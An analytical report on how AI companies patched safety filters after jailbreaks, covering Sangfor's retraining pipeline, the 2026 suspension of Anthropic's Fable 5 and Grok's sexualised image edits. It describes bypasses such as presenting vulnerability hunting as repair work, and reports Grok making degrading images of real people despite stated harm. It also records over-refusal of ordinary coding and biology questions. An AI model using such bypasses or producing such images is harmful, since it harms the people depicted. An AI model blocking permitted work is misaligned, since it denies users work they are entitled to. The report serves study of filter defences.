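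Sangfor's security staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples of it. Software then generates about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, checks them, and retrains the filter. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the generating models produced poor examples.

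The harmless examples are better chosen than in the original experiments. For a new forbidden subject, they are all close to the boundary, such as advice against gambling when the filter has to block help with gambling. For a new style of jailbreak, some harmless requests use the same style. Before one patch, Sangfor's filter caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. The patch reduced the share of harmless requests blocked to 1.7% and left the share of harmful requests caught almost unchanged.

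A new version goes live only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Ming and colleagues count a threat as closed once a version passes this test, which is weaker evidence than showing that later attempts to get past the patch failed. The filter checks only single requests or single exchanges, so it does not cover attacks that build up over a conversation. It also blocks whatever its owner defines as harmful. One of the six threats the paper examines in detail was "territorial-sovereignty misinformation", a political category that another company might not want to block.

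### Checking the training data

A company that retrains its filter on reported jailbreaks lets attackers supply some of the training data. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that people who submit jailbreaks to such a system can corrupt the data it generates, so that the new filter blocks harmless requests or lets harmful ones through.

Companies therefore need to check reports before using them. Ming and colleagues kept human confirmation in their system for this reason, and the two hours it takes are a small part of a process that lasts at least 16. Staff should record where each example came from and limit how much of the training data comes from any one source. They also need to check the generated examples. Sangfor's system does this with criteria written for the particular threat, since a general test for harmfulness may not distinguish a request for gambling advice from a question about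 addiction.

The company needs to test the finished filter on harmful and harmless requests that did not come through the same pipeline, because corrupted data could otherwise affect both the training and the test. If the filter fails, the company must be able to discard the whole update. Sangfor makes this easier by training each version from the same base model on all the examples it has kept. Engineers can return to the previous version without carrying over anything the failed one learned, but they also have to remove the corrupted examples from the stored data before the next round.

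## Retraining a filter under a government order: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic had to retrain a classifier with Claude Fable 5 switched off, because the US government had restricted access to the model three days after its release. Anthropic usually retrains its classifiers while customers keep using the model. The retraining was fairly routine. People argued mainly about how dangerous the reported jailbreak was, and whether stopping it was worth the harm to legitimate users.

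### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic considers the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so it doubled the number of staff working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. These safeguards included filters that sent some requests about cybersecurity and other sensitive subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

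On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers got past those filters. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 PM Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 PM Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable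 way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone by about 10 PM.

Withdrawing a model is a fast but crude patch. The withdrawal of Fable 5 took effect about a day after Amazon's call, and nobody could get around it by rewording a prompt. But it also cut off all other uses of the model for its users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions according to Anthropic.

### The government's reasons

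Officials gave several reasons for the order. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

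The day after the order, David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, according to Sacks's account, which Fortune (2026) reported. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of pleading, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

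Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. S&P Global (2026) also reports that the order went out without an interagency review, which Kessler said a letter of this kind did not require.

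The best argument for the order is that a gap in Fable 5's filter, unlike one in a weaker model's, might expose abilities that attackers could not get anywhere else. An administration official told Axios that the government did not consider other models national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. On that view, it hardly matters if the first answers to get past Fable 5's filter were trivial.

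Lawyers disputed the government's power to issue the order. Export rules cover the release of technology, but users of a hosted model receive only its answers, not its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. Legion Legaltech, a company that challenged the order in court on June 23, made a similar argument.

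### What the Amazon report contained

Katie Moussouris founded Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic showed her the Amazon paper and asked for her opinion, which she gave in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the work as repair. In several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

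Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and check the fix. Anthropic, however, accepts that the researchers got around the safeguards, that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities, and that in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. The two accounts may describe the same output, because a script that checks whether a repair works often has to try the original attack. A filter can't detect the owner's intent from the script alone.

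Anthropic then tried the same cases on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had already said that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

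These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, even though Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because Anthropic called the flaws relatively simple, and even weak models can be expected to find simple flaws. To address the government's worry, someone would have to use the technique on code with flaws that only Fable 5 can find and see whether the filter intervenes. Neither Anthropic nor the officials who defended the order have described such a test.

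More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on June 14 asking the government to lift the restrictions. Moussouris also signed, but noted that her colleagues had not read the Amazon paper. The letter shows how much security professionals valued the model but does not help settle what the researchers found.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this the safety margin. Fable 5 had a much wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model.

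The margin also affects how much a jailbreak can achieve. Suppose a company wants to stop people from forging medical certificates and, to be safe, blocks every question about what a doctor's note contains. A user who gets such a question past the filter has jailbroken it but receives only harmless information. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak would produce a forged doctor's note but might fail for a prescription or a bank statement. A universal jailbreak would work for the whole class of forged documents.

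Anthropic classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 as minor, which does not mean the filter was hard to get past. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, Fable 5's model card records that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic nevertheless said on June 12 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

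In early July, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, breaking into a network to test it, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
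| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws | Allow, although the margin will cause some mistakes |

On this list, finding the flaws described in the Amazon report counts as low-risk dual use, because other models could find them too. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify, because Anthropic calls the reported behaviour borderline but lists exploit development as high-risk. "Borderline" seems fair if the output was a test for a repair, as Moussouris describes. If it was a working exploit, the filter let through something Anthropic meant to block, even though a weaker model could have written it.

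The list also makes classification difficult, because the classifier has to treat a search for flaws differently depending on whether other models could find them. Its only inputs are the request, the code and the answer. These don't show how well GPT-5.5 would have done, so it has to estimate that from signs such as the complexity of the code. A wide margin is one way to allow for errors in the estimate.

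### The retrained classifier

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in the report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier fires, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead, though some other safeguards in Fable 5 were less visible.

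The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and Anthropic gave no figure for variations on it. In the Rapid Response experiments, variations on known attacks got past the retrained filters more often than the original attacks did. The same may well be true here, since programmers have many ordinary ways of asking for a repair.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This endorsement is important because it came from the department that had issued the order. But Anthropic's post doesn't describe the tests or give the scores, and the praise for the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with the decision to suspend the model. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber article, credits CAISI with independently verifying the 99% figure. Anthropic's post doesn't support that claim, because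 it reports only CAISI's general verdict.

In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, the fallback model, could find the same flaws as Fable 5 and produce the same exploit demonstration. A user who repeats Amazon's request may therefore get much the same answer from the weaker model, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevent it. The patch makes more sense as protection against harder versions of the request, for which Fable 5's extra ability would matter, but Anthropic published no results for those versions.

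Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris called this "friendly fire" and pointed out that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. She had predicted in her first post that nobody could meaningfully fix the reported behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's figure suggests that she was too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but the company confirmed the side effect.

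Other users had similar complaints about Fable 5's filters. The Resilient Cyber article reports that Fable 5 handed the conversation to Opus 4.8 during a search for recent research on jailbreaks. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found that ordinary terms such as "CVE" and "impact analysis" often triggered the fallback, and that legitimate security prompts triggered it much more often than Anthropic's "roughly 5% false-positive rate" had suggested. But Anthropic's launch figure was the share of all sessions in which a safeguard fired, rightly or wrongly, so it is a poor guide for people who work in security.

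Fable 5 returned 20 days after Amazon called the government. Anthropic had earlier expected to be able to adjust its classifiers in 1 to 10 days, so the wait was twice its upper estimate, although the suspension kept the public from using the jailbreak for most of that time. Anthropic has not said when the new classifier was ready. Training and evaluating an earlier one took less than three hours, so negotiation and extra testing probably account for much of the delay.

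Anthropic could make this repair only because it runs Fable 5 on servers that it or its partners control. F5, a security company that compares models, notes that hosted models differ from those with downloadable weights in what developers can do after release. Once people have their own copies of a model, its developer can't switch them off or put a new classifier in front of them.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

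Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials in Washington on June 15 and talked with the government almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access, but Fable 5 stayed off.

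The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government knew exactly who would be using it. A company can keep a dangerous ability from people who would misuse it by filtering everyone's requests or by choosing who may make them. Fable 5 was open to the general public, so the filter was essential.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the conditions. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. It remained unclear which changes had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude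 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Anthropic made more specific promises of its own:

- It will give government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- When it learns of a significant jailbreak, it will investigate quickly, notify the relevant agencies, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that they can test those as well.
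- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and show officials its reports on misuse before it publishes them.

The promise to share new safeguards would make future patches easier for the government to audit, but customers and outside researchers would still depend on what Anthropic or CAISI chose to publish. Anthropic opened a programme on the security platform HackerOne for reports from the public. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the programme as unpaid but unusually open. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

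Much of this cooperation is voluntary in principle. An executive order of June 2 invited companies to show advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they declined. A company that leaves a jailbreak unfixed can therefore lose its whole product, so it has a strong reason to patch quickly and also to block too much. Moussouris thinks every US developer now faces pressure to install oversensitive filters to avoid the same treatment.

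### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The trouble in June arose partly because Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It borrows from CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

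The CJS scale has five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to find its level.

Capability gain is how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with the tools they already have. It scores highest when the output matches the work of experts, or greatly speeds up their work, and misuse would have severe consequences. A low-quality mixture of right and wrong answers scores lower, because the attacker still needs expertise to tell them apart. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

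Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

Ease of weaponization covers the effort and the skill with language models needed to turn a known technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that takes many careful attempts could therefore score low even if it is very useful to expert hackers.

Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is public, or so obvious that it might as well be, gets the full score. One that took specialists months to develop, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, scores zero.

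Assessors can raise the resulting level but not lower it. They can raise it if the formula seems to understate the danger, for example because the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, the company has no quick way to patch it, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others. This rule stops a company from arguing for a lower level after an embarrassing result has been scored, but the company could still argue for low scores on the individual axes.

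According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic would, for example, rate a public prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack as CJS-4, and a harmless SQL injection example of the sort found in tutorials as CJS-0.

One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, the capability gain and the severity would both have been large. If the same jailbreak led a model to find Log4Shell today, the gain would be zero and the result would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

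A severity score therefore needs a date, because a jailbreak's score could fall as other models improved, even if the company never patched it. This makes sense if the score is meant to measure how much one jailbreak adds to an attacker's options. But it also means that a competitor can make everyone else's jailbreaks look less serious by releasing a capable model with weak safeguards. Every company could then truthfully say that its own jailbreak added little, even as attackers became better equipped overall.

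### Applying the scale to the Amazon report

The Amazon report is a good test of the draft because Anthropic and the government disagreed about the facts:

| Axis | What the public evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is complete; possibly high if the technique also reaches flaws that only Fable 5 can find |
| Breadth | Above zero, because it worked on several vulnerabilities |
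| Ease of weaponization | Uncertain, because the wording was ordinary but the researchers did several steps by hand |
| Discoverability | High, because a programmer might make similar requests without trying to jailbreak anything |

On Anthropic's account, the first row alone makes the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it was to find. On the government's account, the other rows count too, and the total could be quite high. The scale would not have ended the dispute, but it would have narrowed it to whether the technique gave attackers anything they could not get from other models, which CAISI could test.

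Even a high score would not have justified the suspension by itself, because the draft sets no level at which a company should withdraw a model or a government may order it to. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. By that standard, a report based on known and planted flaws called for a patch to the filter at most. An official who believed that Anthropic was refusing to patch the filter could still argue for stronger measures, but because of the company's response, not the jailbreak's severity.

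CNAS proposed its own test on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also has four axes: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works for, whether it survives long conversations and independent work by the model, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. Anthropic's draft has no direct counterpart to the second. CNAS ties severity to responses ranging from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and assess the risk before the government acts. Under this process, officials would have had the comparison with weaker models before issuing the order rather than more than two weeks after it.

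Resilient Cyber criticises the draft by citing the history of CVSS. For years, US agencies prioritised software flaws largely by their CVSS scores, although research had found that this worked about as well as choosing at random. The scores did not reflect whether attackers were using a flaw or could reach the affected system. Anthropic's scale leaves out similar information. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems, but the scale's axes do not distinguish between them.

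The article also argues that AI companies should not run a scale that rates their own products, and that an independent body such as OWASP would be better. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. A founding member of that project wrote the article, so it is not neutral, but the objection is reasonable because the score depends heavily on which other models and tools assessors include in the baseline. A company with a jailbroken product has an incentive to include as many as possible.

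In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale on its page as an early draft, but it had already begun to use similar language in its release decisions. When it launched Fable 5.1 in September, it reported that neither internal nor outside tests had found evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. On the draft scale, that result would not rule out jailbreaks rated high.

### Loosening the filters

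Anthropic promised on June 30 to reduce the new false positives over the following weeks. It updated the biology filter first, although the government's order had concerned cybersecurity. Moussouris had mocked that filter for reportedly treating bee flatulence as a bioweapons risk. On August 7, 59 days after launch, Anthropic announced a version that cut biology fallbacks by 85%.

The delay partly reflects how hard it is to separate useful biology from dangerous biology. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request to study such a toxin could come from a drug company or from someone who wants to poison people, and a capable attacker will try to sound like a drug company. The new rules therefore let through everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but not professional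 research questions, which now fall back to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic planned to give vetted scientists access to a model with looser filters for that research.

Anthropic described the improvement in two slightly different ways. In August it said that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its tests. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the filter fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be true only if nearly all the original fallbacks came from such questions, which is possible given how broad the first filter was.

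The correction for cybersecurity came with Fable 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives, and tells users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, because an intervention can also be correct. The drop comes partly from a change in Anthropic's rules, which now allow Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, so requests that the old filter was supposed to block go through. Requests for exploit development, penetration testing and searches for flaws in compiled programs still go to an Opus model.

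It is also unclear whether coders now face fewer interventions than they did before the June patch. The 60% cut is relative to the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which presumably include the June classifier, and Anthropic never said how many interventions that classifier had added. Coders face fewer than at launch only if the June patch multiplied interventions by less than 2.5. As a hypothetical example, suppose the filter intervened 100 times in a given amount of coding at launch. If the June patch raised this to 200, a 60% cut would leave 80, but if the patch raised it to 300, the cut would leave 120.

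By September, Anthropic allowed much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a workaround to get in June. The new rules would permit finding the vulnerabilities but not the exploit demonstration. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument all along that the work was ordinary defensive work. The rules also suggest that the June patch was partly a temporary concession that blocked low-risk requests until the company could write a more precise rule.

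Another change in Fable 5.1 may make it harder for Anthropic to find future jailbreaks. In June, Anthropic said it required Fable 5's customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study and fix jailbreaks. Businesses objected, and Anthropic is now building a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud, where the customer's staff will by default do any human review. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. The classifiers still check these customers' requests as they arrive, but if a jailbreak gets through, Anthropic has no stored conversation to review later.

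## Restricting image generation under regulatory pressure: Grok in January 2026

Anthropic retrained Fable 5's filter while the public had no access to the model. Five months earlier, xAI had tried to fix Grok's image tools while people were still using them. It restricted the tools in stages, and after each stage some users could still get the images it was trying to block. Most of these users had never needed a jailbreak, because Grok did what they asked.

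### From late December to January 14

Grok has its own account on X, which replies publicly when users address it in a public post. Users can also talk to the chatbot privately, or use a separate Grok app and website. The state of Virginia says that xAI opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to the Associated Press report *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026).

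Late that month, users began sending Grok's public account photographs of real women and children and asking it to undress them or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimates that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. DeepLearning.AI's *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* puts the number made without consent in the tens of thousands. The two figures may count different things, since some of the 1.8 million images could show invented people or users who uploaded their own pictures. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, based on research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

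xAI first described the problem as an "isolated" lapse and said it was urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards", as the security company Malwarebytes recounts. By January 6, governments around the world were complaining, according to Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. xAI then limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, which partly undid the December launch. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block such images altogether in countries where they are illegal.

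More than two weeks passed between the start of the misuse and the first restriction aimed at the images themselves. If the rate in the Times estimate had held throughout, each day of delay would have added 200,000 images. xAI could have acted faster by switching off image editing until it had a better fix, much as it had disabled Grok on X within a day during the "MechaHitler" episode of July 2025. Staffing may explain some of the delay. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

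### Restrictions by subscription, account and country

The January measures all controlled who could use the image tools, and where:

| Measure | What changed | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| First promise | xAI said it was fixing its safeguards | Not specified |
| Subscription limit | Non-paying users lost image generation and editing | Users without a subscription |
| Clothing restriction | Grok stopped editing real people into revealing clothes | Grok's public account on X |
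| Country blocks | X promised further limits where the images are illegal | Countries that X did not name |

The subscription limit reduced the number of people who could make the images. It may also have deterred some subscribers, since a company can usually identify a paying customer more easily than an anonymous one. But it did not change what Grok would do for a subscriber, and Virginia's lawyers argue that the limit "simply made that generation profitable".

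Blocking by country is consistent with the limited reach of national laws. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator for online safety, says the UK's Online Safety Act protects people in the UK and does not require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere can see. But if the block depends on where the user is, it does not protect a woman in a country that bans such images from a user in a country that allows them.

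It is unknown whether xAI also changed the model. It could have fine-tuned the model to refuse these edits, added a filter that checks finished pictures, or edited the system prompt. Virginia's lawsuit quotes the prompts xAI had published, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. If xAI rewrote those lines in January, it did not add the new version to its public repository.

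### The Reuters retest

Soon after the January 14 announcement, nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, tested how much had changed. Reuters published the results on February 3 as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, and the Irish Examiner carried a full account, *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented stories in which the subjects were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented.

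| Round | Dates | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| Second | January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. In one exchange, Grok continued after a reporter told it that the subject had been abused as a child, and then that the subject had seen the pictures and was crying.

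Grok's public account did much better than the chatbot, which produced the images in Reuters' successful attempts. Reuters found that the account no longer produced sexualised images in the same large numbers, but did not give a success rate for it.

The second round better shows the restrictions' lasting effect, because the first began on the day X announced them, when some might not have taken full effect. The lower share in the second round is weak evidence that xAI had improved anything between the rounds. With so few requests, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The reporters may also have asked for slightly different things. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked about changes between the rounds.

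The failed requests are also hard for an outsider to interpret. Grok produced no sexualised image of the person in 24 cases, 10 in the first round and 14 in the second, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven. In others it gave no response, showed a generic error message or produced pictures of different people who appeared to be AI-generated. A filter might cause any of these results, but so might an overloaded server or a model that is bad at copying faces.

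Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every request. This shows that AI companies were well able to make their systems refuse such requests in January 2026. It doesn't show how those systems would respond to a skilled attacker, because the reporters made their intentions obvious.

The results also suggest that xAI's fix was mainly outside the model. If xAI had trained the model to refuse these edits, the chatbot should have refused them too, unless it ran on a different model from the public account. The retest is weaker evidence about the country blocks. At least one successful request came from a reporter in London, but creating an intimate image without consent became illegal in Britain only on February 6, so X may not have counted Britain as a country where it had to block such edits.

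### Coverage across product surfaces

A company usually offers one model through several surfaces, such as an app, a website, a public account and an API. Restricting one surface protects people from misuse there but leaves the others unchanged. Virginia alleges that after January 14 users could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. It also alleges that users openly traded jailbreaks for Grok's existing limits, and that Musk's companies did not promptly fix them. The lawsuit relies heavily on news reports, so its claims are not independent confirmation, but the claim about the app and website is consistent with what Reuters found.

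A patch may prevent much less misuse if it covers only some of the ways people can reach a model. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot fulfils 1,000 requests a day for forged doctor's notes, 600 through its public account and 400 through its app. The company then patches the public account, blocking 95% of the requests there. This stops 570 requests and leaves 430. If users retry half of the blocked requests in the app, however, another 285 succeed and the total rises to 715. The patch has then reduced the number of forgeries by less than 30%.

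Starting with the public account was still reasonable. Grok's public replies showed the altered pictures to other users, often including the people in them, without further effort from the person who had asked. A picture made in a private chat does harm when someone shares it, and not every user does. That was a reason to fix the public account first, but by late January xAI had had two weeks to deal with the chatbot.

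Changing the model, or a filter that every surface uses, stops users from getting around a restriction by opening another app. Such a change takes longer to test and affects more people if it goes wrong. A company can compromise by restricting every surface crudely at first, then loosening the restrictions as the better fix becomes ready. Companies also need a list of every place they offer a model, including the API.

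### Ofcom's case and the limits of the Online Safety Act

Ofcom contacted X on January 5, gave it until January 9 to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on January 12. When X announced its restrictions, Ofcom called them "a welcome development" but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong.

The British investigation does not cover all of Grok. Ofcom explained on February 3 that the Online Safety Act mainly regulates services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. Grok's public replies on X fall under the Act because other users see them. They were the easiest part of Grok for Ofcom to regulate, and also the part xAI had restricted most. The Act generally does not cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless the picture is pornographic. Ofcom therefore said it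 could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, although it was still considering a case about age checks there.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has wider scope in this respect. On February 3, it opened an investigation of X and xAI that covers how xAI developed Grok and how the companies deployed it. The regulator is asking, among other things, whether they had suitable safeguards against making harmful images from people's personal data, a question that would also apply to private chats.

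Ofcom has also run its own tests. Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures, records that Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts and devices it controls. Such an audit is a good way to check a patch because the regulator does not have to take the company's word for what changed. It resembles the Reuters retest, but Ofcom can combine it with the power to demand internal information.

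According to Ofcom's official case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the investigation was still open as of October 14, but Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had discovered that accounts without a verified age could, in certain circumstances, see pornography that X was supposed to keep from them. This fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it immediately, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without making any finding. Ofcom planned a further update before the end of 2026. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

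### The European and American cases

The European Commission opened its investigation on January 26. When X announced the January restrictions, the Commission promised only to assess them carefully, and Vergnolle still described the case as undecided on December 3. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports, and none assessed Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle, who studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok, argues that X should have included Grok in the reports because it is either part of X or a related system.

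If the Commission agrees with her, platforms will find it harder to leave a chatbot out of their risk assessments by treating it as a separate product. That would encourage them to check every interface to the chatbot before launch, when adding a restriction is easier than rushing out a patch later.

American states are relying on consumer protection law. California began an inquiry in January, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies, including X and the former xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, an order against further violations and the surrender of any profits from them.

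Virginia's case includes a claim that X made "false, deceptive or misleading" statements in January about stopping Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. A court would presumably have to compare the announcement with what Grok still allowed on each surface. If Virginia wins, a company that announces a fix will need to say which surfaces it covers and test the others before implying that the problem is solved. SpaceX Super Intelligence says it promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it takes action against their accounts and notifies the police.

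### Removal deadlines and bans

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, sets the clearest deadline. It requires covered platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The requirement covers AI-generated images as well as photographs, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. It took effect on May 19, 2026, after Grok's images had spread widely on X.

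The removal deadline applies to covered platforms, which the Act defines mainly as services that give the public a forum for content from users. That definition fits X much better than it fits a private chatbot. If someone uses Grok to make an intimate image of a colleague and posts it on X, X has 48 hours to remove it once the colleague complains. The removal rule does not require xAI to stop Grok from making another, and a new image that is not an identical copy would need a new request. At the rate of early January, Grok could have posted about 400,000 more sexualised images in those 48 hours.

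The Act also covers only intimate images, broadly meaning nudity or sexually explicit conduct. Reuters notes that its reporters neither requested nor received full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the Act might not cover the pictures in its test.

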